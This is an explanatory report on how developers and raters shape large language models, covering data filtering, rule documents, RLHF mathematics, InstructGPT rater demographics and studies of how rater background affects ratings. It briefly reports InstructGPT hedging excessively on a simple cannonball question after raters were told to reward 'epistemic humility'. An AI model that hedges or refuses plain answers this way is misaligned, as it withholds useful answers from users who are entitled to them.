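# Whose Perspectives Large Language Models Encode: The Influence of Developers and Raters

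## How people's judgements enter a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, and the organisation that builds it then trains it further to act as an assistant. People make choices at every stage. Developers make most of these choices, and the term here covers anyone at the organisation who chooses the data, writes the rules or designs the training. Raters, also called annotators, labellers or crowdworkers, are the people whom developers pay or ask to write, score or compare answers. Neither group is representative of humanity, and researchers have spent several years trying to measure how much this affects what models say and how they say it.

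*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how OpenAI writes the public document that describes its models' intended behaviour. In one example, a user asks a chatbot, "Can you help me write a business plan for a tobacco company?" Answer A goes straight to regulation, costs and competitors, while answer B opens with ethical questions the founder should settle first. OpenAI's staff marked A as the right answer and B as a violation. A doctor who treats lung cancer might well do the reverse, and facts about tobacco can't settle who is right. The chatbot's answer usually reflects the judgements of several people, most of whom have never met.

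### The text a model starts from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. Millions of people wrote that text, mostly for the web and without intending it to train a model. Developers decide how much of it to use in training.

Most companies publish little about this step. The fullest recent record is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released together with its training data. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language removed 84.6% of them, and the language filter kept only documents containing English. After the team deleted duplicates, 9.7 billion documents remained.

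A small program then gave each document a quality score. The developers trained it to distinguish examples of good text from random web text, without writing down a definition of quality. The good examples came from conversations with AI assistants and from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the older method that this one follows, which used the forum answers that other users had voted highest. People who voted on an English-language forum in the 2010s therefore have a small influence on the text used to train a model today.

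In one example curve from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-scoring 40% of documents are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. The team also chose the balance of topics by training many small models on different mixtures and keeping the mixture predicted to give the best test results, which sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software. The people who wrote those tests therefore also influenced the choice of training data. The approach was still in use in November 2026, when *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a new quality classifier and a similar repetition schedule over twenty quality tiers.

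This stage determines how likely the model initially is to give each answer to the tobacco question. A model trained on many business guides and few public-health campaigns will lean towards A before anyone has written a rule about it.

### Rules and rater instructions

Developers also write documents that set out how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens of people have contributed text, and representatives of several departments approve the result. The company also collects public feedback, but its employees make the decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that being "helpful and safe" results from "inherently value-laden decision-making", and that making the model more intelligent would not remove the need for such decisions.

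A rule document is good evidence of what developers want but weaker evidence of what a model does. OpenAI describes its own document as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its current models. Lambert (2025) adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that outsiders cannot tell how much effort a company puts into making a model follow its document. A mediocre document that developers enforce strictly may shape a model more than an excellent one they mostly ignore.

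Raters usually work from a separate set of instructions, and here small differences in wording change the job. The philosopher Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three things a rater might be doing:

- **Extension.** The rater applies the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time for. "Which best fits company policy?" is an instruction of this kind.
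- **Evidence.** The rater reports on something outside the company, either a fact or the views of a community, as in "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?"
- **Authority.** The rater helps to decide how the system should behave, as a representative of the public.

The same conscientious rater could judge the tobacco answers differently under each. Many real instructions call for helpful, truthful and harmless answers without specifying whose idea of harm to apply, so raters have to guess. Coyne suspects that this guesswork explains part of the disagreement that researchers often find among raters.

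### Sample answers and comparisons

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers teach it the form of an answer by training it on sample questions with good replies. In the early years, people wrote many of these replies. According to Lambert, other models now write most of them because they do it better and more cheaply than most human writers, except on some of the hardest problems.

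The judgement of one company's developers can then enter another company's model. Ettinger and colleagues took many of their sample answers from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They then filtered the results, removing, among other things, examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". They list no filter for any other country's political values. That may be a sensible choice for an American institute, but it still reflects the developers' judgement.

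The next stage is preference tuning, which trains a model to favour answers that people or other models judged better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers then usually reduce the rating to a plain win or loss. The winning answer may still be incorrect, because the rater only compares it with the other one. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the comparisons for the most popular models, and a small contract runs for about six weeks and costs around half a million dollars.

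At this stage raters do decide, but within limits that developers set. Developers choose the raters and can drop those who disagree with them. OpenAI's researchers screened raters this way for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely for themselves. Coyne reads the OpenAI project as extension and the Anthropic one as evidence. The same rating task can therefore bring different people's views into a model.

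Sometimes no rater takes part. For the reasoning version of their model, Ettinger and colleagues paired an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model and always treated the large model's answer as the better one.

These two steps strongly shape a model's voice, meaning its default manner when nobody has asked for a persona. Voice includes dialect, tone, choice of examples, background assumptions and stance. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style. The lecture on ethics in answer B reflects voice as much as opinion.

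### From comparisons to a tuned model

Raters can compare only a tiny fraction of the answers a model might give. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score that predicts how raters would choose. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, the probability that a rater prefers A is

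P(A over B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

The predicted split depends only on the gap between the scores, so equal scores predict an even split. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted splits match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The formula includes nothing about who the rater was. If 60% of comparisons favour A, the reward model learns the same gap whether every rater was mildly inclined towards A or a large group liked it and a small group detested it.

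Developers then tune the language model to earn high scores without drifting too far from where it began. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the solution to that trade-off:

tuned probability of A = base probability of A × exp(beta × rA) / Z

The base probability is the probability the model gave an answer before preference tuning. Z is the sum of the same product over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Beta sets how strongly the reward changes the base probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, doesn't use a separate reward model but is designed to reach the same solution.

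Suppose two groups of raters compare the tobacco answers. Members of group X prefer A 70% of the time, and members of group Y prefer it 20% of the time. The developers hire a pool that is 80% X and 20% Y, so the pool prefers A 60% of the time (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%), which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that the base model is indifferent between the two answers and beta is 5. Tuning raises the odds to the fifth power, to about 7.6 to 1, so the tuned model gives A about 88% of the time. If the pool were split evenly between the groups, it would prefer A 45% of the time, which is odds of about 0.82 to 1, and the tuned model would give A about 27% of the time. These numbers are fictional and only illustrate the mechanism; measured effects come later.

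| Pool of raters | Pool prefers A | Tuned model gives A, beta = 1 | beta = 5 | beta = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All X | 70% | 70% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 80% X, 20% Y | 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 50% X, 50% Y | 45% | 45% | 27% | 12% |
| All Y | 20% | 20% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The 88% is higher than even group X's preference for A. Nobody in the example wanted that result, which comes from combining a divided pool's judgements into one score and then optimizing the model for that score. The pool's preference is exactly even when 60% of its raters belong to group X. Near that point, a modest change in hiring produces a large change in the model's answers.

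A beta of 5 is not extreme. *OLMo* (2024), which describes an early predecessor of Olmo 3, gives a beta of 0.1 for DPO. DPO's formula divides the reward by beta, while the formula above multiplies it by beta, so the equivalent here is 10. Real training only approximates the formula, and real answers differ in many ways at once, so shifts in practice are unlikely to be this clean.

The result also depends on the base model. If it began with only a 20% tendency towards A, the pool of 80% X and 20% Y would raise that to about 65%, well below 88%. Values from pretraining can persist through preference tuning, and Christian and colleagues found them in the reward models too.

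### When raters disagree

Developers and researchers often check ratings by measuring how much raters agree. The simplest measure is how often two raters give the same verdict, but some matches happen by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and more disagreement than chance gives a negative value. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers how acceptable various everyday actions were. Alpha was 0.51 among the volunteers who had lived longest in English-speaking countries.

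A low alpha can mean that raters are careless or confused, or that they disagree for good reasons. In the tobacco example, two raters drawn at random from the 80/20 pool agree 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses, and a manager could easily write the data off as noise. But raters agree more often within each group than across groups. Two members of X agree 58% of the time, two members of Y 68%, and one of each only 38%.

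Coyne argues that agreement measures are a sensible quality check when raters are supposed to agree on something, such as a fact or the developers' own policy. But when raters are supposed to represent a divided public, dropping those who disagree discards the information the developers were paying for.

### AI feedback and the system prompt

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly use AI feedback, meaning judgements from a model that follows written rules. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In this method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using principles from a written list. It also uses such principles to pick the better of two answers, and these picks replace raters' comparisons in preference tuning.

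Developers influence the model most directly here, because they write the principles. In one variant, Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to represent the public writes them. People who wrote the web text used in pretraining also have an influence. A principle against harmful answers does not define harm, and as Coyne points out, the model relies on its pretraining for the definition. On the tobacco question, whether the judging model rates a lecture as helpful or preachy depends on its pretraining text and its own earlier tuning.

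Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, and AI preference data is the reverse. Consistent judgements can be a problem. Under the formula, if an AI judge picked A 95% of the time, a model tuned with beta = 5 would almost never give B. How the leading companies divide the judging between people and models is unknown. In one published example, Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen3 32B, a Chinese model, to score their own model's answers in open-ended conversation from 0 to 1.

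The last point of entry is the system prompt, which involves no training. It is text that whoever runs a chatbot places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, with instructions on tone, topics and limits. Developers write system prompts for their own products, and outside companies write their own when they build on the model. Either can change theirs in an afternoon. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but this promise does not cover what other companies build. Users also have some power, since they can change most defaults by asking for a different tone or point of view. For example, they can ask for the ethical questions first.

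### Three claims that need separate evidence

Positionality is the perspective a person has because of their social position and experience. Santy and colleagues apply the term to datasets and models too, because the many human choices behind them can leave them closer to some people's views than to others'. Their example is a filter for abusive language whose builders start from American English. It may miss "presstitute", an insult aimed at journalists in India, even though nobody meant to exclude Indian users. This research most often finds a WEIRD perspective, that of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which are over-represented in both psychology experiments and AI data.

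Discussions of the subject tend to treat three claims as one, although each can be true without the others: that the workforce is skewed, that the skew changes models' outputs, and that the change makes those outputs wrong or unfair.

A head-count can show that a workforce is skewed, but not that the skew affects the model. If two groups of raters both preferred answer A 60% of the time, the mix of the two groups would have no effect on the model. To show that the skew changes outputs, researchers have to vary the raters or the developers while holding the rest of the process constant, or find a natural comparison that comes close. A resemblance between a model's answers and one group's opinions suggests that the group had an influence, but pretraining text, the rule document or an AI judge could each have produced it without the raters' influence.

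Whether the change makes an answer wrong depends on the question. A false account of a wedding custom, given because nobody who knew the custom checked it, is an error by anyone's standard. The tobacco answers have no such standard, so the complaint about them has to be about fairness. Coyne's distinction between the roles raters can play matters to that complaint. If raters only extend the developers' judgement, an unrepresentative pool is not a fault in itself, and critics should take their objection to the developers. If raters supply evidence about harm, leaving out the people who would suffer it makes the evidence worse. If raters' authority rests on representing the public, an unrepresentative pool is a defect even when a representative one would have led to the same answers.

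## What the records say about who builds and rates the models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, gives one of the most detailed public accounts of a rating workforce, though it is now more than four years old. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The contractors wrote sample answers, ranked the model's outputs and carried out the main evaluations. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, which is included in the paper's appendix.

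### The InstructGPT raters

The paper's nationality percentages each represent only a few people. Four respondents were Filipino (22%), four were Bangladeshi (22%) and three were American (17%), with one each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. These percentages fit 18 answers, so one person probably skipped the question. About 74% of the group were under 35, and about 89% had a university degree, though nobody had a doctorate. Most of the group were not from Western countries, and their education levels were far from typical of any country.

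None of the 19 respondents identified as Indigenous, but that is weak evidence about the other 21 or so contractors. If two of the 40 contractors had been Indigenous, a random sample of 19 would have missed both about 27% of the time. The form's categories were also rather American. It grouped Indigenous people under "Indigenous / Native American / Alaskan Native", and the published table has no South Asian category. Ten respondents chose "Southeast Asian" although only four were Filipino, presumably because the Bangladeshis had no closer option.

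OpenAI's raters had a different demographic makeup two years earlier. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), about training a model to write better summaries, includes a similar optional survey. Those raters also had a range of backgrounds, but were "more likely to be White and American". Any claim about where a company's raters come from therefore needs a date, and probably a project name.

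### How OpenAI chose and instructed them

OpenAI's researchers tested candidates for InstructGPT in four ways:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
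- Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The final choice was subjective, with soft cutoffs at 75% agreement on the first two tests and a grade of 6 on the third. OpenAI's researchers wanted a team that could recognise offence across many groups, but wrote that they could not legally hire on demographic criteria. The fourth test instead asked candidates whether they felt comfortable judging, which is a poor substitute because people can feel confident without knowing what a group finds offensive.

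A cutoff of 75% is stricter than it sounds, because OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time in the earlier summarising project. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a candidate who passed seems to have matched the researchers about as well as they matched each other. Screening like this can produce a workforce of many nationalities with fairly uniform judgement. A Bangladeshi applicant, for example, had a good chance of being hired if they ranked answers as OpenAI's staff did, but not if they consistently applied other standards.

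OpenAI checked whether its results depended on which raters it had chosen. It hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the screening, and used none of their work in training. These raters also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. They agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters. OpenAI also divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters in their training data and 69.6% of the choices of new raters.

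This is decent evidence that InstructGPT was not fitted to the quirks of a few individuals. It probably shows little about culture, because both checks drew on people from the same two suppliers, and the paper does not describe the five groups as differing in nationality. The comparison with GPT-3 was also lopsided, with raters preferring the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time. People who would disagree about the two tobacco answers can easily agree that a model that answers the question is better than one that rambles.

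Once hired, the raters received training, worked from detailed written instructions and discussed difficult cases with the researchers in a shared chat room. For the final evaluations, the American company tried to avoid parochialism by telling raters to reward answers that did not assume "football" meant American football or "the president" meant the president of the United States. Other wording still reflected its American origins. On the rating form, raters marked whether an answer "denigrates a protected class", and "protected class" is a term from American anti-discrimination law. In borderline cases, raters were to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That standard suits a company selling a service, but it also makes the decision depend on the rater's own taste.

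The researchers also changed the raters' priorities between phases. Raters put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore rank the same two answers differently in each phase, even if their own views had stayed the same.

In one case the researchers suspected that their own instruction had made the model hedge too much. They had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning answers that admit uncertainty. When they asked the finished model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. They ran no experiment to test their explanation. If it is right, the excess caution came from the researchers in California rather than from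 raters in Manila or Dhaka.

### "Who are we aligning to?"

The InstructGPT paper names several groups whose preferences shaped the model and adds that many people affected by the model had no say in it.

| Group | What they contributed | What the paper records about them |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Sample answers and rankings | Survey of 19 out of about 40 |
| Researchers | Choice of raters, instructions, rulings on edge cases | No demographic figures |
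| OpenAI's customers | Most of the requests that raters ranked answers to | Mostly came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees |
| Everyone else affected | Nothing directly | Customers do not represent them |

Customers mattered because a model learns most about the situations that appear in its training. Customers wrote about 80% of the requests used to train the reward model and all of those used in the final stage of tuning. The raters wrote most of the requests used for sample answers. At least 96% of the material was in English. The waitlist had started with OpenAI employees, and the researchers admit that this tilted the customer base towards the company's networks.

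Few of the requests were openly about values. Raters marked 7.7% of the reward model's training requests as asking for an opinion and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. They did not label every request, but if the second figure holds for all 33,207, about 365 asked for a moral judgement. To limit costs, usually only one contractor ranked the answers to each request. The model's most direct training in moral judgement may therefore have come from a few hundred requests, most of them ranked by one person. It would also have received many less obvious lessons from ordinary requests, where answers still vary in tone and assumptions.

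The researchers suggested that averaging raters' preferences may be wrong when an answer concerns a minority, and that the views of raters from that minority might deserve more weight. They also wrote that no system could match everyone's preferences at once, and did not claim that they, their raters or their customers were the right people to ask. They thought one way forward was to build models that different groups could adapt to their own values.

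It is unclear whose judgement the rankings recorded. Most of the surveyed raters were not Western, but an American company wrote their instructions, chose them partly for agreeing with its staff and settled their hard cases. Critics who attribute a model's values to the raters' nationality overlook the company's influence. But the raters did not simply apply the company's judgement. Although they had passed the screening, read the same instructions and used the same chat room, they disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Something other than the instructions decided those cases, whether background, personal taste or carelessness.

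Raters' nationality should matter more when their instructions leave a question open than when they settle it. A group with the same nationalities could have judged rather differently under Anthropic's looser 2022 instructions.

### Who does the rating now

Journalists, unions and campaigners supply much of the recent evidence on this workforce. Kenya is one well-documented location. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reported that Kenyan workers still do underpaid work in AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots, and that some have organised through the Data Labelers Association. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the American union CWA, covers data workers in the United States. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), from the Dutch research group SOMO, describes data workers' work as essential but largely precarious.

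Testimony from workers can show that people in a country do this work and on what terms, but only the developer and its suppliers could know what share of a particular model's ratings came from there. "Data worker" is also a much broader term than "rater", since it includes people who label images or clean data and may never compare two chatbot answers.

Working conditions may still affect the judgements that developers collect. The complaints in CWA's report include time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation standards. A rater who could lose the work and doesn't know how the company will assess it has reason to guess what the company wants to hear. By contrast, all 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey agreed that their instructions were clear, and 17 agreed that their pay was fair. However, they were a small team in close contact with the researchers, and the survey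 came from the people who hired them.

The other recent change is the demand for professionals. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar workers to teach their own jobs to AI models. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the better-paid workers in this market include professionals facing layoffs, writers short of work, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The lower-paid work continues too. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to write autopsy reports, for which people must first sort and label large amounts of material.

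Experts are better raters when an answer can be right or wrong, since a pathologist will catch errors in an autopsy report that a general rater would miss. They also bring the outlook of their profession. The lung cancer doctor who preferred the ethical questions about tobacco would be well suited to checking medical facts, but might carry that preference into the ratings. InstructGPT's raters were already highly educated, so hiring for expertise probably makes the workforce less representative of the general public, regardless of how it changes where raters come from.

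Some models may have no raters to count. In a 2024 survey of company disclosures, several developers stated that they used no human labour to create their training data. The Olmo 3 team showed that another company's model can write the sample answers or score the results. A demographic survey of the developer's own contractors would then miss the people whose judgements mattered, who had worked on the other model, possibly in another country and some years earlier.

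### How much developers disclose

That 2024 survey was an edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score AI companies out of 100 for what they reveal about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that it then fell to about 40. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a commercial AI developer can evidently disclose much more than most do.

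The drop somewhat overstates the change, because the researchers substantially revised their criteria in 2025. But they found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to publish, and training data was among the subjects on which companies revealed least. The researchers had to gather the information they used to score six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, themselves.

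When the index began in 2023, every company in it was opaque about data labour. The 2025 edition no longer treats data labour as a separate category and places it under data acquisition, where companies can earn credit for publishing the instructions they give to data workers. This is a sensible request because the instructions would probably explain more about a model's answers than a table of raters' nationalities, though anyone studying the puzzle above would want both.

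### The developers

OpenAI asked its contractors about their age, gender, ethnicity, nationality and education. The InstructGPT paper doesn't report this information for the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, although they had more control over the result than any single contractor.

Location is the easiest thing to establish. Nine of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored have their headquarters in the United States, two in China, one in France and one in Israel. The researchers selected these companies for their importance, so the count gives only a rough picture of where decisions are made, and it doesn't show where the staff grew up. Even a complete breakdown of a company's staff by gender or nationality would be an imperfect guide to its models, because most employees never write rules for the models. For example, the dozens of contributors to OpenAI's Model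 Spec are a small fraction of its staff.

The make-up of these companies is also changing. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions now make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, and that hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. By August 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Each remaining employee may have more influence, and AI systems, which a staff survey can't describe, are doing a growing part of the work.

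There is much better evidence on what developers believe. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to Anthropic's staff and to American adults in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about its future. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of those staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

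*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes its methods. The 1,334 staff came from every department and answered an internal poll. The 10,980 members of the public belonged to an online panel that people join by choice, so adults who don't use the internet were missing. The public could also answer "don't know", an option the staff lacked, and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers. None of this fully explains the gap. If 21% had chosen "don't know" on the Nobel question and all of them had said yes instead, the public figure would have risen only to about 52%. In a repeat survey in September, the public figure was 44%.

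The gap extends beyond one company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) found that 73% of AI experts and 23% of the American public were positive about AI's effect on jobs, although both groups expected it to harm elections and personal relationships.

These surveys compare Anthropic's staff with Americans at large, so the differences between the two groups are not a simple divide between the West and everyone else. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was similarly strong in both groups. They think the groups differ mainly in their experience of what AI can do. Positionality can come from a job as well as from a country. This could affect a model. For example, a developer who expects AI to do most office work by 2030 may have firm views on how a chatbot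 should answer a student who asks whether to train as an accountant. But the surveys measured expectations about AI, not moral or political values, and nobody has shown that these expectations affected Claude's answers.

Like any head-count, the InstructGPT survey records who the raters were but not whether their backgrounds affected their rankings. To find out, researchers would have to compare how, say, Filipino and American raters ranked responses to the same requests. The published records don't allow this comparison, because OpenAI usually had only one person rank the responses to each request and its demographic survey was anonymous.

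## Whether a rater's background changes the rating

OpenAI's records don't allow a comparison of ratings by rater background, but academic researchers have made one by recruiting people from several groups and having them rate the same text. Ratings differ between groups, though usually not by much, and the size of the gap depends heavily on what the text is about.

### Offensive comments and polite emails

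POPQUORN, a 2023 dataset from Pei and Jurgens's *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, covers the widest range of tasks. It contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people, sampled to match the American population on sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, from 1 to 5. In another, 506 people rated how polite 3,718 work emails were, also from 1 to 5. Each person rated 50 items.

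Pei and Jurgens then estimated how much two groups' ratings of the same item would differ if the groups' other characteristics were the same. The table gives these differences in points on the five-point scale.

| Groups compared | Offensiveness of comments | Politeness of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters minus White raters | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Hispanic raters minus White raters | −0.30 | 0.00 |
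| Aged 60–64 minus aged 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Women minus men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| Graduate degree minus high school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 |

The largest gaps are about a third of a point. Black raters gave higher scores than White raters in both tasks, rating the comments more offensive and the emails more polite. People in their early sixties also gave higher scores than the youngest raters in both tasks. Pei and Jurgens see such gaps as valid differences in perspective, but they could partly reflect a habit of using the upper end of a scale, whatever the question.

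The margins of error are also too narrow, because the statistical model treated one person's 50 ratings as 50 independent pieces of evidence. If a tenth of the unexplained variation came from raters' individual habits, the true margins would be about 2.4 times as wide, and the 0.18-point gap between Black and Asian raters on offensiveness would not be statistically significant. Small gaps can also be unstable. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) reports that men gave higher scores than women (1.77 against 1.58) in a subset of 1,000 offensiveness ratings, but the full dataset shows almost no difference between men and women rating the same comment.

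Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the scores that earlier raters had given the same comments. White raters' averages had a correlation of 0.66 with the old scores (1 would be a perfect match), compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens infer that the earlier raters were probably mostly White. But a sample that mirrors the United States supplies around six White ratings per comment and about one Black rating, and an average of six is much steadier than a single rating. Raters agreed only weakly on this task (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29). At that level of agreement, ratings from one White rater per comment would have a correlation of about 0.42 with the old scores. The difference in the number of raters could therefore explain nearly the whole gap.

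### Beliefs and race

Race and age are stand-ins for experiences and opinions that researchers can sometimes measure directly. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing. Participants also answered questionnaires about their politics and attitudes.

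On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and White participants rated them 3.59. The gap was 0.30 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

Raters' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did. Raters who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), as did raters with more conservative politics (−0.37). Squaring these correlations shows that the beliefs accounted for about 26% of the variation between raters and politics for about 14%. Race accounted for about 1% in this sample, which was 85% White.

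The 26% is somewhat inflated. It applies to each person's average over five posts, which is steadier than a single rating, and one of those posts itself played down anti-Black racism, so the questionnaire and the rating task partly measured the same thing. Sap and colleagues' second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, was closer to ordinary rating work. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but raters' race and politics were not significantly linked to those ratings.

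They had also expected White raters to find African American English more offensive than Black raters did, but neither study found this. In the second study, however, conservative raters scored these posts as both more offensive and more racist. A developer who balances a rating team by race could still end up with raters who mostly share the same politics. OpenAI's survey of the InstructGPT raters would not have revealed this, because it did not record political views.

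### Judging whether a chatbot is safe

Reddit comments differ from the answers that developers train models on. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each answered 16 safety questions about all 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 judgements of each conversation, compared with the three to five that most rating projects collect.

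Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed these ratings together with others from the United States and India. In one conversation a user wrote, "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence explains the gap, which seems very plausible. But they chose this conversation as an illustration, and with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about seven of 350 conversations that split raters evenly.

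Averaged over all 1,340 conversations, race alone made no clear difference once other characteristics were held constant, but combinations of characteristics did. Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters of either sex to call one safe. These estimates come from few people, as the pool contained only 24 Asian raters outside the South Asian category. They also report a strong effect of age, but their text and graph captions are inconsistent about its direction.

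The pool included ten people who identified as Indigenous, which the researchers believed was a first for a study of this kind. These raters seemed especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, but ten people are too few to represent a category that covered American Indians, Alaska Natives, Indigenous Mexicans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders.

Professional background also mattered. Google's in-house safety experts disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the 350 conversations, almost always rating as unsafe conversations that the majority rated safe. These experts write guidelines for raters, so their views on safety probably influence models more directly than those of any demographic group in the pool.

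### Choosing between answers

Two large projects compared which answers people in different countries prefer. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100.

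The ranking of the models changed with the participants' region of birth. One of Meta's small Llama 2 models fell seven places among people from Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among people from Africa. However, random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so some of the regional movement is probably noise. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a region's ranking reflects what people there asked about as well as what they liked. The researchers found a few cases in which many people had asked nearly the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and their scores still differed.

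One experiment in PRISM is still informative, although the models it tested are long obsolete. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew panels from their American sample, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Panels of 100 men tended to pick worse models for the population than representative panels of 100 did. Panels of 100 White people picked slightly better models for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but worse ones for people who weren't White, a loss that an average over everyone would have hidden. Even the most popular model was the top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the four answers, compared with 25% for a random pick.

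The other project came from Meta. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Everyone who saw a given prompt chose among the same four answers. One was a Llama model's default answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to differ in values. In most sets, those three differed on one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare societies: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus economic and physical security.

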